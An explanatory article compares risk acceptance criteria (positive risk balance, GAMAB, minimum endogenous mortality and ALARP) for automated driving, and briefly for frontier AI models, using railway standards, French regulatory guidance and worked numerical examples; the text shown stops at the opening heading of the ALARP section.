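# Positive risk balance, GAMAB, MEM and ALARP as acceptance criteria for automated driving and frontier AI

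## Acceptable risk: the terms and units needed

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule or a number used to decide whether the danger left in a technical system is low enough to accept. The literature on automated driving mostly discusses four: positive risk balance, GAMAB, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) and ALARP. A German ethics commission proposed positive risk balance in 2017. The other three are older and appear in EN 50126, a European railway safety standard. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applied them to motorway driving. Developers of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, now face a comparable decision, but the worst harms they must consider have no accident record.

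Regulators have to decide whether each driverless service may operate, and in 2026 US regulators allowed one service and restricted another. In July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, allowed Amazon's Zoox to charge fares for rides in a robotaxi built without a steering wheel (Vimal, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis*). In November California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had driven into a construction closure, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo maintains that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Both judgements can be right, because a fleet can have a good average safety record and still handle one situation, such as roadworks on a freeway, badly enough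 to worry a regulator.

Even with better engineering, the regulator or the company has to decide how much risk to accept. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) argues that developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, and that an overly cautious car gives up the mobility people want from it. A driverless fleet that covers enough distance will sometimes kill someone, as human drivers do.

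### The system and its operating conditions

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a driver supervising. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) numbers driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person but works only under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, falls outside the definition.

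Those conditions are the system's operational design domain. The definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) covers weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at speeds up to 80 km/h and when there is no snow. California's order removed freeways from the area where Waymo could drive but still allowed it on city streets.

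Any comparison with human drivers has to use accident rates from the kind of road in the system's domain. Junietz and colleagues point out that motorways are among the safest roads per kilometre driven. Comparing a motorway system with the accident rate for all roads therefore makes it look safer than it is. A driverless car must also refuse trips outside its domain and respond safely if conditions change on the way, whereas in an aircraft the human pilot is expected to stay out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the definition of safety should include this requirement.

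### Risk, and whose risk it is

Risk combines the frequency and severity of harm, usually by multiplying them, but there is no standard weighting for severity. For example, two hypothetical fleets each drive a billion kilometres. Fleet A has one fatal crash and fleet B has ten severe-injury crashes. If one fatal crash counts as much as ten severe-injury crashes, as Junietz and colleagues assume, the fleets carry equal risk. If it counts as much as twenty, fleet A carries twice the risk of fleet B.

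Analysts estimate the risk of a whole system by adding up the risks of many situations. For example, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes each scenario in the operational design domain and multiplies the car's exposure to it by the probability of a crash and the crash's consequences. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in 100,000 km, the car hits one such child in a thousand, and one in ten of these collisions is fatal. This scenario then adds one death per billion kilometres to the total.

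The result also depends on what counts as harm. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, counts physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, adds damage to property and the environment and the injury or death of animals. Koopman and Widen compare the two and describe a case that fits neither well. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person, but delaying a fire engine endangers the people waiting for it.

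ISO 26262 defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures" (quoted in Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). Automatic emergency braking, for example, prevents many rear-end collisions but fails to prevent others, and occasionally it brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it. The residual risk includes both the collisions it fails to prevent and the ones it causes.

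Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given system will kill or injure one exposed person. For example, a commuter who rides in an automated car on the motorway might have a one in 100,000 chance of dying in it each year. Societal risk is the harm to the whole population, so it grows with the number of people exposed even if each person's individual risk stays the same. At the commuter's level of risk, we would expect one death every hundred years among a thousand commuters and ten deaths every year among a million.

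The risk to people outside the cars changes as the fleet grows, because they meet automated vehicles more often. Junietz and colleagues therefore treat users, passers-by and society separately. Users get a benefit in return for the risk, while passers-by may see only the danger.

Societal risk also includes the number of people one event can kill. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the same result for ten crashes in a year that kill one person each as for one faulty software update that kills ten people in a morning, but most people do not see the two as equal. The formula leaves out aversion to disasters, personal benefit and the feeling of control, all of which affect what people will accept.

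### Per year, per kilometre, per hour

Analysts state the risk of death in several units, and a criterion in one unit is of little use for judging evidence in another. Deaths per person per year suit individual risk because they can be compared with the risks from work, illness or other technologies. Road statistics usually give rates per kilometre, and technical requirements often use rates per hour of operation.

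Converting between them takes one assumption about how much a person travels and another about speed. Junietz and colleagues, drawing on a 1986 review by Fritzsche, put the accepted risk of death at work at about 10⁻⁵ per person per year, or one in 100,000. For their motorway example they assume 4,000 km a year at an average of 100 km/h. Then:

- per kilometre: 10⁻⁵ ÷ 4,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one death in 400 million km;
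- per hour: 4,000 km take 40 hours, so 10⁻⁵ ÷ 40 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one death in 4 million hours.

The 4,000 km is the distance one person travels in a year, not the distance one car drives. A robotaxi may cover it in a couple of weeks, but with hundreds of different passengers, each exposed to only a small fraction of the yearly limit. The rate per kilometre needed to meet that limit depends on how far a person travels. Someone who travels 40,000 km a year needs a system ten times safer per kilometre, at 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, to stay under the yearly limit of 10⁻⁵. If the regulator instead fixes the rate at 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per kilometre, this person's yearly risk rises to 10⁻⁴.

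Aviation shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Most aviation accidents happen at take-off or landing, so airlines count accidents per flight. Junietz and colleagues cite a rate of about one fatal accident in ten million flights. Someone who takes two flights a year therefore has a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which they estimate is roughly a tenth of the risk of driving on a motorway. At twenty flights a year, the risk from flying is of the same order as the risk from motorway driving.

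Rates can also differ in their numerator, which may count fatal accidents or deaths. A fatal accident can kill several people, so the rate of fatal accidents is lower than the rate of deaths. Junietz and colleagues ignore this difference when they calculate the user's risk, which is reasonable for a car with one occupant but less so for a full minibus.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Car makers' existing definition of safety contains none of these units. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". ISO 21448, a companion standard, adopts the same wording (ISO, 2022).

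ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, covers harm caused by malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by equipment that works as built but is not good enough, such as an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and stops the car. Much of the danger in automated driving is of this second kind, because it depends on cameras, radar and machine learning.

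Neither definition sets a number or specifies whose moral concepts are valid and whether one death in 400 million kilometres violates them. ISO 26262 prescribes safety measures rather than an acceptable level of risk. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is exposed to the situation and how well the driver or others can control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and each level has its own list of required measures. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard states neither the acceptance criteria behind the levels nor how much risk the measures must remove.

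This worked tolerably well while there was a driver. If a person can overrule an assistance system, that person's driving ability serves as the yardstick for accepted risk, and nobody has to write it down. An automated driving system has no driver to provide that yardstick, so European rules make the manufacturer define its own acceptance criteria. ISO is preparing a new edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary and closed comments on a working draft in March 2026, but the 2018 definition still applies.

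The average figures that companies publish differ from the definition in another way. According to Koopman and Widen, the industry in practice reduces the risk of each hazard until none is unreasonable by itself, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the remaining risks. NHTSA has also historically pursued particular defects without weighing a vehicle's net effect on safety. A car can therefore pass on total risk but fail on a single behaviour, or the reverse.

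### From acceptance criterion to validation target

An acceptance criterion sets the level of risk that counts as acceptable. ISO's example is a reasonable level of one accident per X km, taken from traffic statistics, but ISO 21448 also allows criteria without numbers. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls a criterion global if it applies to a whole operational design domain and scenario-based if it applies to one situation. A safety argument can contain both.

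An acceptance criterion specifies how safe the system must be. No test measures that directly, so developers also need a validation target, which is a test result that counts as showing the criterion is met. A typical target is a set number of test hours without hazardous behaviour.

Betschinske and colleagues set out how to get from one to the other, using an example from ISO 21448. Emergency braking that triggers for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, so the criterion is that it must not do this more often than human drivers cause such collisions. Say that drivers in some country cover 500 billion km in a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions. This is one per 5 million km, and the highest acceptable rate, A, is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per km. If false braking occurs at random at a constant rate A, the chance of seeing none over a distance τ is e^(−Aτ). The developer chooses a small probability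 α of letting a system that is too dangerous pass, sets e^(−Aτ) equal to α and solves for the distance:

τ = −ln(α) ÷ A

With α at 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the target is 15 million km without a false braking. If one occurs earlier, the system fails the test. The developer may not keep driving to improve the average, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system above 5%.

Driving fifteen million kilometres is expensive but possible. At the fatality rate from the conversion above, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per km, the target becomes 1.2 billion km without a death, which would take a hundred cars almost fourteen years of driving day and night at 100 km/h. If the software changed during that time, the earlier kilometres might no longer count. The formula also assumes that the test routes cover the situations the system will meet in use, including those nobody has thought of. Betschinske and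 colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening such tests and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. Junietz and colleagues conclude that statistical proof becomes feasible only once production cars are on the road. A regulator may therefore have to decide without proof that the system meets the criterion, even when the criterion itself is clear.

### Relative, absolute and procedural criteria

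Acceptance criteria differ in how they limit a system's risk. A relative criterion compares the risk with that of an existing system that society already accepts, called the reference system. An absolute criterion sets a fixed limit, regardless of how risky other systems are. A procedural criterion requires the developer to keep reducing risk until further reduction is no longer reasonable.

GAMAB (French for "globalement au moins aussi bon") and positive risk balance are relative criteria. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, and positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving. MEM is an absolute criterion that caps individual risk at a small fraction of the lowest death rate of any age group. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British safety law and is mainly procedural. It requires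 risk in a middle band to be reduced until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) lists criteria beyond these four, from outside the car industry, and starts from the view that "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number. Dividing the criteria into kinds is useful mainly because each kind needs different evidence. A relative criterion needs a trustworthy accident rate for the reference system. A ceiling needs no reference system, but it does need an estimate of the new system's absolute risk. A procedural criterion requires the developer to know which further safety measures exist, what they cost and roughly how much harm each would prevent.

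The criteria can also lead to different verdicts. An automated motorcycle with half the death rate of an ordinary one passes a comparison with motorcycles, but motorcycling is so dangerous that it may still exceed any ceiling meant for the general public. If a robotaxi is safer than human drivers and below the ceiling, but its maker has left out a cheap sensor that would prevent a few more deaths each year, only the procedural criterion gives a reason to refuse it.

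## GAMAB: at least as safe as an accepted existing system

GAMAB limits deaths per year on a new metro line to the number on an equivalent line that people already use, so nobody has to decide how many would be too many.

The principle comes from French railways. According to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, a decree of May 2003 later made it a legal requirement for urban guided transport such as metros and tramways. The decree words the same test as "globalement au moins équivalent" (overall at least equivalent), abbreviated GAME, whereas GAMAB uses "aussi bon" (as good).

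Engineers elsewhere in Europe mostly know the principle from EN 50126. Part 2 of the current edition, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), calls it GAME and covers it in Annex A, alongside ALARP and MEM, as a method of defining risk acceptance criteria. The annex is informative, meaning that it gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a railway can comply with EN 50126 without using GAME. The main text, which does set requirements, includes a closely related method, the "use of a reference system", as one of three ways to judge a risk. The standard sets neither a target level of safety nor an approval process. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, confirmed this edition in May 2026.

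### The comparison step by step

1. The developer chooses a reference system that does an equivalent job and whose risk people accept.
2. The developer establishes the reference system's risk, from accident records or an analysis of its design.
3. The developer estimates the new system's risk in the same units and with the same boundaries. If the old line's figure includes falls from platforms, the new line's figure must include them too.
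4. The new system passes if its total risk is no higher than the reference system's.

In symbols, with R as the total risk added up over all hazards, the criterion is R(new) ≤ R(reference).

"Globally" means that the comparison applies to this sum, not to each hazard. In a hypothetical example, a city plans a driverless metro line and uses an existing line with drivers as the reference. The new line has doors along the platform edge, which prevent most falls onto the track, but it has no staff on board to lead passengers out of a burning train.

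| Deaths per billion journeys | Existing line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Falls onto the track | 4 | 1 |
| Fire on a train | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

The new line passes with 3 deaths against the old line's 5, although its fire risk is twice as high. It would still pass with 4 deaths from fire, four times the old figure. The total also doesn't show that one fire can kill many people at once, whereas falls usually kill one at a time.

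French guidance limits this kind of offsetting. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), which covers automated road transport, tells developers to argue safety one dangerous event at a time. They may offset the risk of one event against another only where they cannot reduce the risk of a particular event enough by itself, and they must then consider how acceptable society finds that type of event. A stricter maintenance or operating rule can also make up for a weakness in the design. But developers may not offset a new service's crashes with the lives saved when people switch to it from driving.

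The comparison sometimes needs no numbers. If the new line uses the same trains and signals as the old one, an analyst can list every difference between them and show that none reduces safety. The new line is then at least as safe, even if nobody knows the risk of either. The argument fails if the list leaves something out, so STRMTG requires developers to justify that it is complete. The differences include how people use and maintain the system, as well as its equipment.

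### What the comparison takes for granted

GAMAB works only if an equivalent system exists and people accept its present risk. A numerical comparison also requires knowing how large that risk is.

An equivalent is usually easy to find for a metro line but much harder to find for a new kind of vehicle. How hard depends on how much similarity the regulator demands. French law requires a comparable service or function, which might allow a driverless shuttle to be compared with a bus. For a detailed comparison of differences, however, STRMTG wants a reference of the same type, so an automated road system must be compared with another automated road system. That reference must also have run for at least two years with good results, under comparable conditions, in France or, failing that, in a country with EU or equivalent safety rules. The first system of its kind has no such reference. Even the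 second needs its own route analysis, because STRMTG considers every route unique.

The next premise is that people accept the existing risk. EU rail law makes the same assumption when it applies its risk assessment method to changes in the rail system. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), a paper from the Lloyd's Register group's rail business, states that "the premise is that the current situation is safe". Van Veen thought this was true of western European railways at the time, because serious accidents were very rare, but doubted that it would stay true automatically as the systems became more complex.

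Continued use is weak evidence of acceptance. Passengers may not know the risk, or may have no other way to get to work. Van Veen describes a public that expects "zero error" from railways and is shocked by any serious accident. These passengers may accept the absence of accidents so far without accepting a small probability of one. STRMTG addresses part of this problem by rejecting any reference system whose operation has revealed a safety shortfall.

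The reference system's risk can also be hard to estimate. Suppose ten automated shuttles each drive 30,000 km a year for two years and kill nobody. They meet STRMTG's minimum period but have covered only 600,000 km. By the formula used earlier for validation targets, this rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one fatal accident per 200,000 km, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per km. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) gives the actual rate on ordinary French roads as 6.31 × 10⁻⁹ per km, about 800 times lower. Two years of operation can therefore reveal frequent faults but provide almost no evidence about the rate of fatal accidents. An old national railway has a far longer record, but even that record contains few examples of a disaster that happens once in several decades.

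### The three routes in EU rail law

EU rail law mandates a common safety method for risk assessment, now in Regulation 402/2013. The method offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, so it does not depend on a reference system being available. The main part of EN 50126-2 contains the same three.

The simplest route is to follow a code of practice. Van Veen explains that if legislation prescribes how hard a new train must brake and the train brakes that hard, the developer need not ask whether this is safe enough. Another route, which follows the logic of GAMAB, is to compare the system with a similar one. Van Veen gives the example of station platforms, which have been built in more or less the same way for over 170 years.

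The remaining route, explicit risk estimation, requires analysts to work out how often each hazard will occur and how severe its consequences will be. Here the regulation sets an absolute limit for equipment whose technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophe. Van Veen reports that it requires no further risk reduction if the failure occurs at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous running. Tests alone cannot confirm a rate that low, so engineers have to rely on calculations from the design.

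Explicit estimation is the only route left when a system is too new for the others, but it is also weakest for such systems. Van Veen warns that for a wholly new subject most of the data would be educated guesses, and that people can identify only the risks they can imagine. Many organisations also sort risks with a matrix of likelihood and severity whose thresholds they choose themselves, so one may reject a risk that another would tolerate. Van Veen still recommends the exercise because it makes designers think about safety, which is a good reason to do the analysis but does not make the resulting estimate trustworthy.

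### Does the principle tighten over time?

If each new system must be at least as safe as the last and some are safer, the permitted risk should fall over successive generations. For example, if a metro line with 3 deaths per billion journeys replaces one with 5, the line after that can have at most 3.

This works only if developers must use the newest or safest reference. If they can choose, a developer whose design would cause 4 deaths can compare it with the older line and pass. GAMAB also never requires an improvement, so a series of systems exactly as dangerous as the first would all pass. STRMTG describes the aim of equivalence as avoiding a step backwards.

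French law separately pushes developers to improve on the reference system by requiring them to take account of advances in engineering practice and operating experience since it was designed. They must identify where the old design departs from current standards and justify any departure they keep. If they modify only part of a system, this duty covers only that part. STRMTG fixes the applicable standards as of the date an approved independent assessor accepts the preliminary safety file, so that the requirements do not keep changing during a project.

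Risk can drift upwards if the comparisons are imprecise. Suppose the data cannot distinguish a system from one that is 10% more dangerous, and each of five successive replacements is worse by that amount. No difference would show up in any comparison, but the last system would be 61% more dangerous than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Comparing each replacement with the original as well would expose the drift. A developer who compared each new AI model only with its predecessor would face the same problem.

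A strict ratchet can keep a less safe system in service. If the only acceptable reference is the safest line in the country, at 3 deaths per billion journeys, a replacement that would reduce an old line's figure from 8 to 4 fails, and the old line keeps running at 8. EN 50126 does not have to be applied to unmodified existing systems, so it would not force the operator to close or improve the old line.

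### French rules for automated road transport

Decree 2021-873 of June 2021 extended GAME from rail to road transport. According to STRMTG's summary, it covers vehicles up to full automation, provided that a remote operator supervises them and they keep to predefined routes or areas. The resulting article R. 3152-2 of the transport code requires the overall level of safety for users, operating staff and third parties to be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of systems providing comparable services or functions. The same duty applies to automated goods transport. If no comparable system exists, the developer may carry out a specific safety study instead.

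STRMTG's guides are not law, but developers who follow them can presume that they comply. For each hazard, the guides give priority to existing regulations and recognised technical standards. If none exist, the developer can compare the system with a reference or analyse the risk in detail. In the detailed analysis, the developer may use a standard from another field if it fully covers the hazard. For example, bus rules on handrails can cover falls by standing passengers. Bus rules on fire extinguishers are not enough by themselves for a shuttle with no staff on board, so STRMTG calls for a separate analysis.

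That analysis can include a numerical target for collisions. STRMTG starts from French accident data for 2015 to 2019 and multiplies the rates by 0.2. The factor reflects two things: the EU's goal of reducing road casualties, and the use of a competent and careful driver as the benchmark instead of the average one. For fatal accidents this gives:

| Setting | Recorded rate per km | Rate × 0.2 | Distance per fatal accident at the lower rate |
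|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 billion km |
| National roads | 7.92 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 630 million km |
| Other roads | 6.31 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 790 million km |
| Urban public transport | 2.84 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 180 million km |

Police records miss many accidents without deaths, so STRMTG first multiplies the non-fatal rates by 2.9 for motorways and 3.4 for the other two kinds of road. Developers may add further safety margins because the technology is new. They also subtract the share of accidents that a numerical target for electronics and software cannot address, such as those caused by mechanical failure or those where the vehicle is hit from behind at a red light. Experts must estimate that share until operating data are available.

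These figures set the target at one fifth of the recorded accident rate, although the principle's name means only "at least equivalent". Positive risk balance takes human driving as its reference by definition, whereas under GAME the developer proposes a reference and an assessor reviews it. The fatal accident rate for urban public transport is 4.5 times that for "other roads", perhaps because buses work in crowded streets and carry more people. A small driverless shuttle could plausibly count as a bus or as a taxi, and choosing the bus comparison would allow it 4.5 times as many fatal accidents per kilometre. STRMTG lets developers combine the rates to fit the service, or use other data if they can show that these are more representative.

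All these rates are averages, and STRMTG does not accept a high risk in a particular place or in particular conditions just because the average is good. If the vehicles handle one junction badly, the developer might have to change its layout. If the vehicles cannot cope with heavy rain, the service may have to stop when it rains.

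## Minimum endogenous mortality: a ceiling set by the lowest death rate

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the yearly death rate of the age group least likely to die, whereas STRMTG's numerical targets all start from accident records. MEM allows a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of that death rate, or about one death a year per 100,000 people exposed. The limit is the same for a metro, a cable car or a fleet of robotaxis, however dangerous the alternatives are.

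Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe MEM as a principle that Germany applies to transport systems, much as France applies GAMAB. The 1999 edition of EN 50126 already contained MEM. A 2007 CENELEC guide, since withdrawn, explains how to apply MEM but leaves safety targets to the railway and regulatory authorities.

### From a child's death rate to a limit

1. Analysts plot yearly death rates by age. The rate drops after infancy, reaches its minimum at about ten years and then climbs into old age.
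2. They take the minimum, written Rₘ, as the baseline. The usual figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or one death among 5,000 children. According to Junietz and colleagues, EN 50126 relies on mortality rates from the 1980s.
3. They assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, such as trains, lifts and power tools, and give each system an equal share.
4. The limit for one system is Rₘ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

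For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on a metro, the yearly limit converts to 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. A limit meant to protect every individual has to be set for heavy users like this commuter.

Injuries need their own limits. If each step down in severity counts a tenth as much, as Junietz and colleagues assume for road accidents, the matching limits are 10⁻⁴ serious injuries and 10⁻³ light injuries per person per year. Over 50 years, a person using a system exactly at these limits would have a 0.05% chance of dying in it, a 0.5% chance of a serious injury and about a 5% chance of a light one.

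By some other standards, 10⁻⁵ is lenient. It equals the accepted risk of death at work. According to the review by Fritzsche that Junietz and colleagues use, people accept only about a tenth of that risk from dangers they do not choose, such as a train or plane crash, and about a hundredth from chemical plants and nuclear power. *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design* (Sykora, Holicky and colleagues, 2018) also gives 10⁻⁶ a year as a typical limit on individual risk.

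### Accidents that kill many people at once

A fixed limit on individual risk does not distinguish between a passenger dying alone and dying with 300 others, because the passenger's own risk is the same in both cases. MEM accounts for the difference with a curve called differential risk aversion, which lowers the permitted individual risk for systems whose accidents can kill many people.

Suppose that M people use a system and that its only type of accident happens F times a year and kills N of them. Each user's yearly risk is then F × N ÷ M. Keeping this below a limit L means that

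F ≤ L × M ÷ N

This example of the curve assumes a million users. The limit stays at 10⁻⁵ for accidents that kill up to 100 people, and above 100 it falls in inverse proportion to the number killed. The threshold and slope are illustrative.

| Deaths per accident | Limit on individual risk per year | Accidents allowed | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 a year | 10 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 years | 10 |
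| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100,000 years | 0.1 |

Up to the threshold, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so average deaths stay the same. Above it, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer. Sykora and colleagues write limits of this kind as F ≤ a × N⁻ᵏ, where a is a constant. A k of 1 is neutral between one large accident and many small ones, and a higher k reflects aversion to large ones. In the table, k is 1 up to the threshold and 2 above it.

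Engineers disagree about how averse to be to accidents that kill many people. A 1998 international standard for structures gave an example with k equal to 2. Sykora and colleagues also report less averse criteria, which Diamantidis and colleagues derived from Italian, Austrian and German railway accidents. These allow 10⁻⁹ accidents per train-kilometre if an accident kills about 3 people, 10⁻¹⁰ if it kills about 30 and 10⁻¹¹ if it kills about 300. Multiplying each rate by the deaths gives 3 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per train-kilometre every time, so the criteria are risk-neutral. Extra strictness for disasters may match public feeling, but it can increase total deaths. If a railway spends its safety budget on preventing one fire with 1,000 deaths, when the same money would prevent 2,000 single deaths at level crossings, 1,000 more people die.

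Car crashes rarely kill more than a few people, so cars would normally stay on the flat part of the curve. This is less clear for a software fault shared by many cars. If one update caused 500 fatal crashes in a morning, the ceiling in the example would be 10⁻⁵ if each crash counted as a separate accident and 2 × 10⁻⁶ if they all counted as one.

The curve also does not depend on the number of vehicles in use, although total deaths grow with the fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* raises this objection to MEM and the other three criteria. If a driver assistance system causes 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and 100,000 cars each use it for 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one death is about 10%. With a million cars, it is 63%.

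Fraunhofer proposes making critical failures so rare that nobody expects one anywhere in the fleet during the product's lifetime. This suits an assistance feature that people could do without. It is harder to defend for a system that replaces human drivers, because as the fleet grows, the requirement becomes stricter and a fleet safer than human drivers would save more lives.

### Why ten-year-olds, and why 20

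Basing the limit on the lowest death rate guarantees that nobody's risk of dying rises by more than 5%, whatever their age. An added risk of 10⁻⁵ per year raises the death rate of ten-year-olds by 5%, but it raises the risk of an adult with a one in 500 yearly chance of dying by only 0.5%. Giving each age group its own limit would have absurd results. Under the same 5% rule, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year could be exposed to a metro with a one in 400 chance of killing them that year.

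A single ceiling for all ages also treats people equally. It fits an approach to risk reduction that Haugen and Rausand describe, in which no member of society should bear a risk above a given level. But the percentage increase in the death rate is only one way to choose that level. The added chance of death is one in 100,000 at every age, but a child who dies loses more years of life than a pensioner, so a regulator who cared mainly about years lost would set a stricter limit for children and might accept a looser one for everyone else.

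The choice of age group doesn't mean that children are most exposed to the system, so assessors still have to find out who is. For example, a shuttle may pose a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year to the average resident of a town, which is well below the ceiling, but 2 × 10⁻⁵ to a child who crosses its route twice a day, which is above it.

The number 20 has a weaker basis. Junietz and colleagues explain it only by saying that people are normally exposed to several technical systems, which would support 10 or 50 just as well. Actual risks aren't equally divided among systems either. The same paper cites a risk of death on the road of about 10⁻⁴ per person per year, so road traffic alone takes up ten of the 20 shares.

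The factor may be better read as a definition of "not significant", with 5% as the cut-off. Whether an increase of that size is noticeable depends on how many people the statistics cover. In a country with a million ten-year-olds, about 200 die each year at the old baseline, and chance alone typically shifts that total by about 14. A system at the limit would add 10 deaths, which would be hard to notice. Among ten million children with the same death rate, it would add 100 deaths to 2,000, which would be easier to notice because chance typically shifts that total by only about 45.

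Dividing by 20 also requires a rule for what counts as one system. If five robotaxi companies serve a city and each fleet counts as a separate system, the criterion allows a pedestrian a total risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If automated driving counts as one system, the companies have to share 10⁻⁵, and a sixth company can enter only if the others become safer or drive less. A developer could also increase its permitted risk by presenting the vehicles and the remote control centre as two systems.

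### Which deaths count

Because the limit is a fixed fraction of Rₘ, it tightens whenever child mortality falls. Using recent German mortality rates, Junietz and colleagues calculate a limit of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the original. A metro with an individual risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would have passed on the 1980s figures but would fail now, even if its trains, signals and accident rate had not changed.

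If people tolerate less risk from any single danger as life gets safer, the limit should arguably fall with the death rate. Junietz and colleagues suggest correcting older estimates of acceptable risk for the change in mortality, and they expect death rates to go on falling. But death rates may change for reasons unrelated to technology. A better treatment for childhood leukaemia would lower Rₘ and oblige metro builders to make their trains safer, even though the metro was no more dangerous to passengers. An epidemic among children would loosen the limit. Regulators could at least keep the limit constant during a project by fixing the year of the mortality table at the start, much as STRMTG fixes the applicable technical standards.

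How much medicine affects the limit depends on which deaths the baseline includes, and sources disagree on this. Haugen and Rausand define endogenous mortality as deaths due to "technological facts", including work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself and sport, although "endogenous" means arising from within, which suggests disease. Junietz and colleagues use general mortality rates, which cover both illness and accidents.

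The numbers fit deaths from all causes better than deaths from technology alone. The updated limit implies that about one ten-year-old in 20,000 now dies each year from any cause. If the older figure of one in 5,000 covered only deaths from technology, then children in the 1980s died from technology at four times the rate at which they now die from all causes, which is possible but unlikely.

On this reading the word "endogenous" is wrong, because the baseline includes children who die in traffic. Including those deaths also makes the limit partly circular. If a country's roads become more dangerous and the death rate of ten-year-olds rises by 4 × 10⁻⁵, the ceiling for every new technical system, including new road vehicles, rises by 2 × 10⁻⁶. Leaving out accidents would remove the circularity but lower the ceiling. Counting only technological deaths, as Haugen and Rausand do, would remove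 the influence of medicine, but the limit would then depend entirely on how dangerous existing technology is, a dependence that a fixed ceiling should avoid.

### No reference system, and no credit for lives saved

Junietz and colleagues point out that MEM, unlike GAMAB, does not need a reference system. A regulator can therefore apply MEM to the first passenger drone, and a ceiling is an option for frontier AI models for the same reason. MEM's limit also stays the same however dangerous the existing system is. If a town's old minibuses kill one regular passenger in 20,000 each year, GAMAB would accept new ones that are equally deadly, but MEM would require them to be at least five times safer.

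The regulator still needs to estimate the new system's absolute risk. By the same formula as for validation targets, a trial would need about 300,000 person-years of use without a death to show at 95% confidence that the risk is below 10⁻⁵ per year. A pilot service with 1,000 regular passengers would take 300 years to accumulate that much use.

MEM also leaves out what people gain from the system and the harm it prevents. Suppose ten million people use ordinary cars with a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁴, so 1,000 die each year. Automated cars that halve the risk to 5 × 10⁻⁵ would save 500 lives a year, but their risk would still be five times the ceiling. If the regulator rejects them, 500 more people die each year until someone builds a car ten times safer than the old ones. A new amusement ride with a yearly risk of 9 × 10⁻⁶ would pass, even though it would kill 90 people a year if ten million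 used it and would prevent no deaths.

Whether the automated cars pass depends on how the principle is worded. In Junietz and colleagues' version, the risk from the system itself must not exceed a twentieth of the minimum endogenous mortality, so the cars fail. Haugen and Rausand's version limits the increase in mortality that results from a new transport system. The cars could pass this version, because replacing ordinary cars with safer ones lowers mortality. But to calculate the net change, the regulator has to know how many people would have died in the old cars, which makes the old cars a reference system.

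## ALARP: reducing risk until further measures cost far more than they gain

An amusement ride whose risk is just under MEM's ceiling passes even if its operator could halve that risk with a better seat latch. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires the operator to fit the latch unless it costs far more than the extra safety is worth.

### From a mining accident to the 1974 Act

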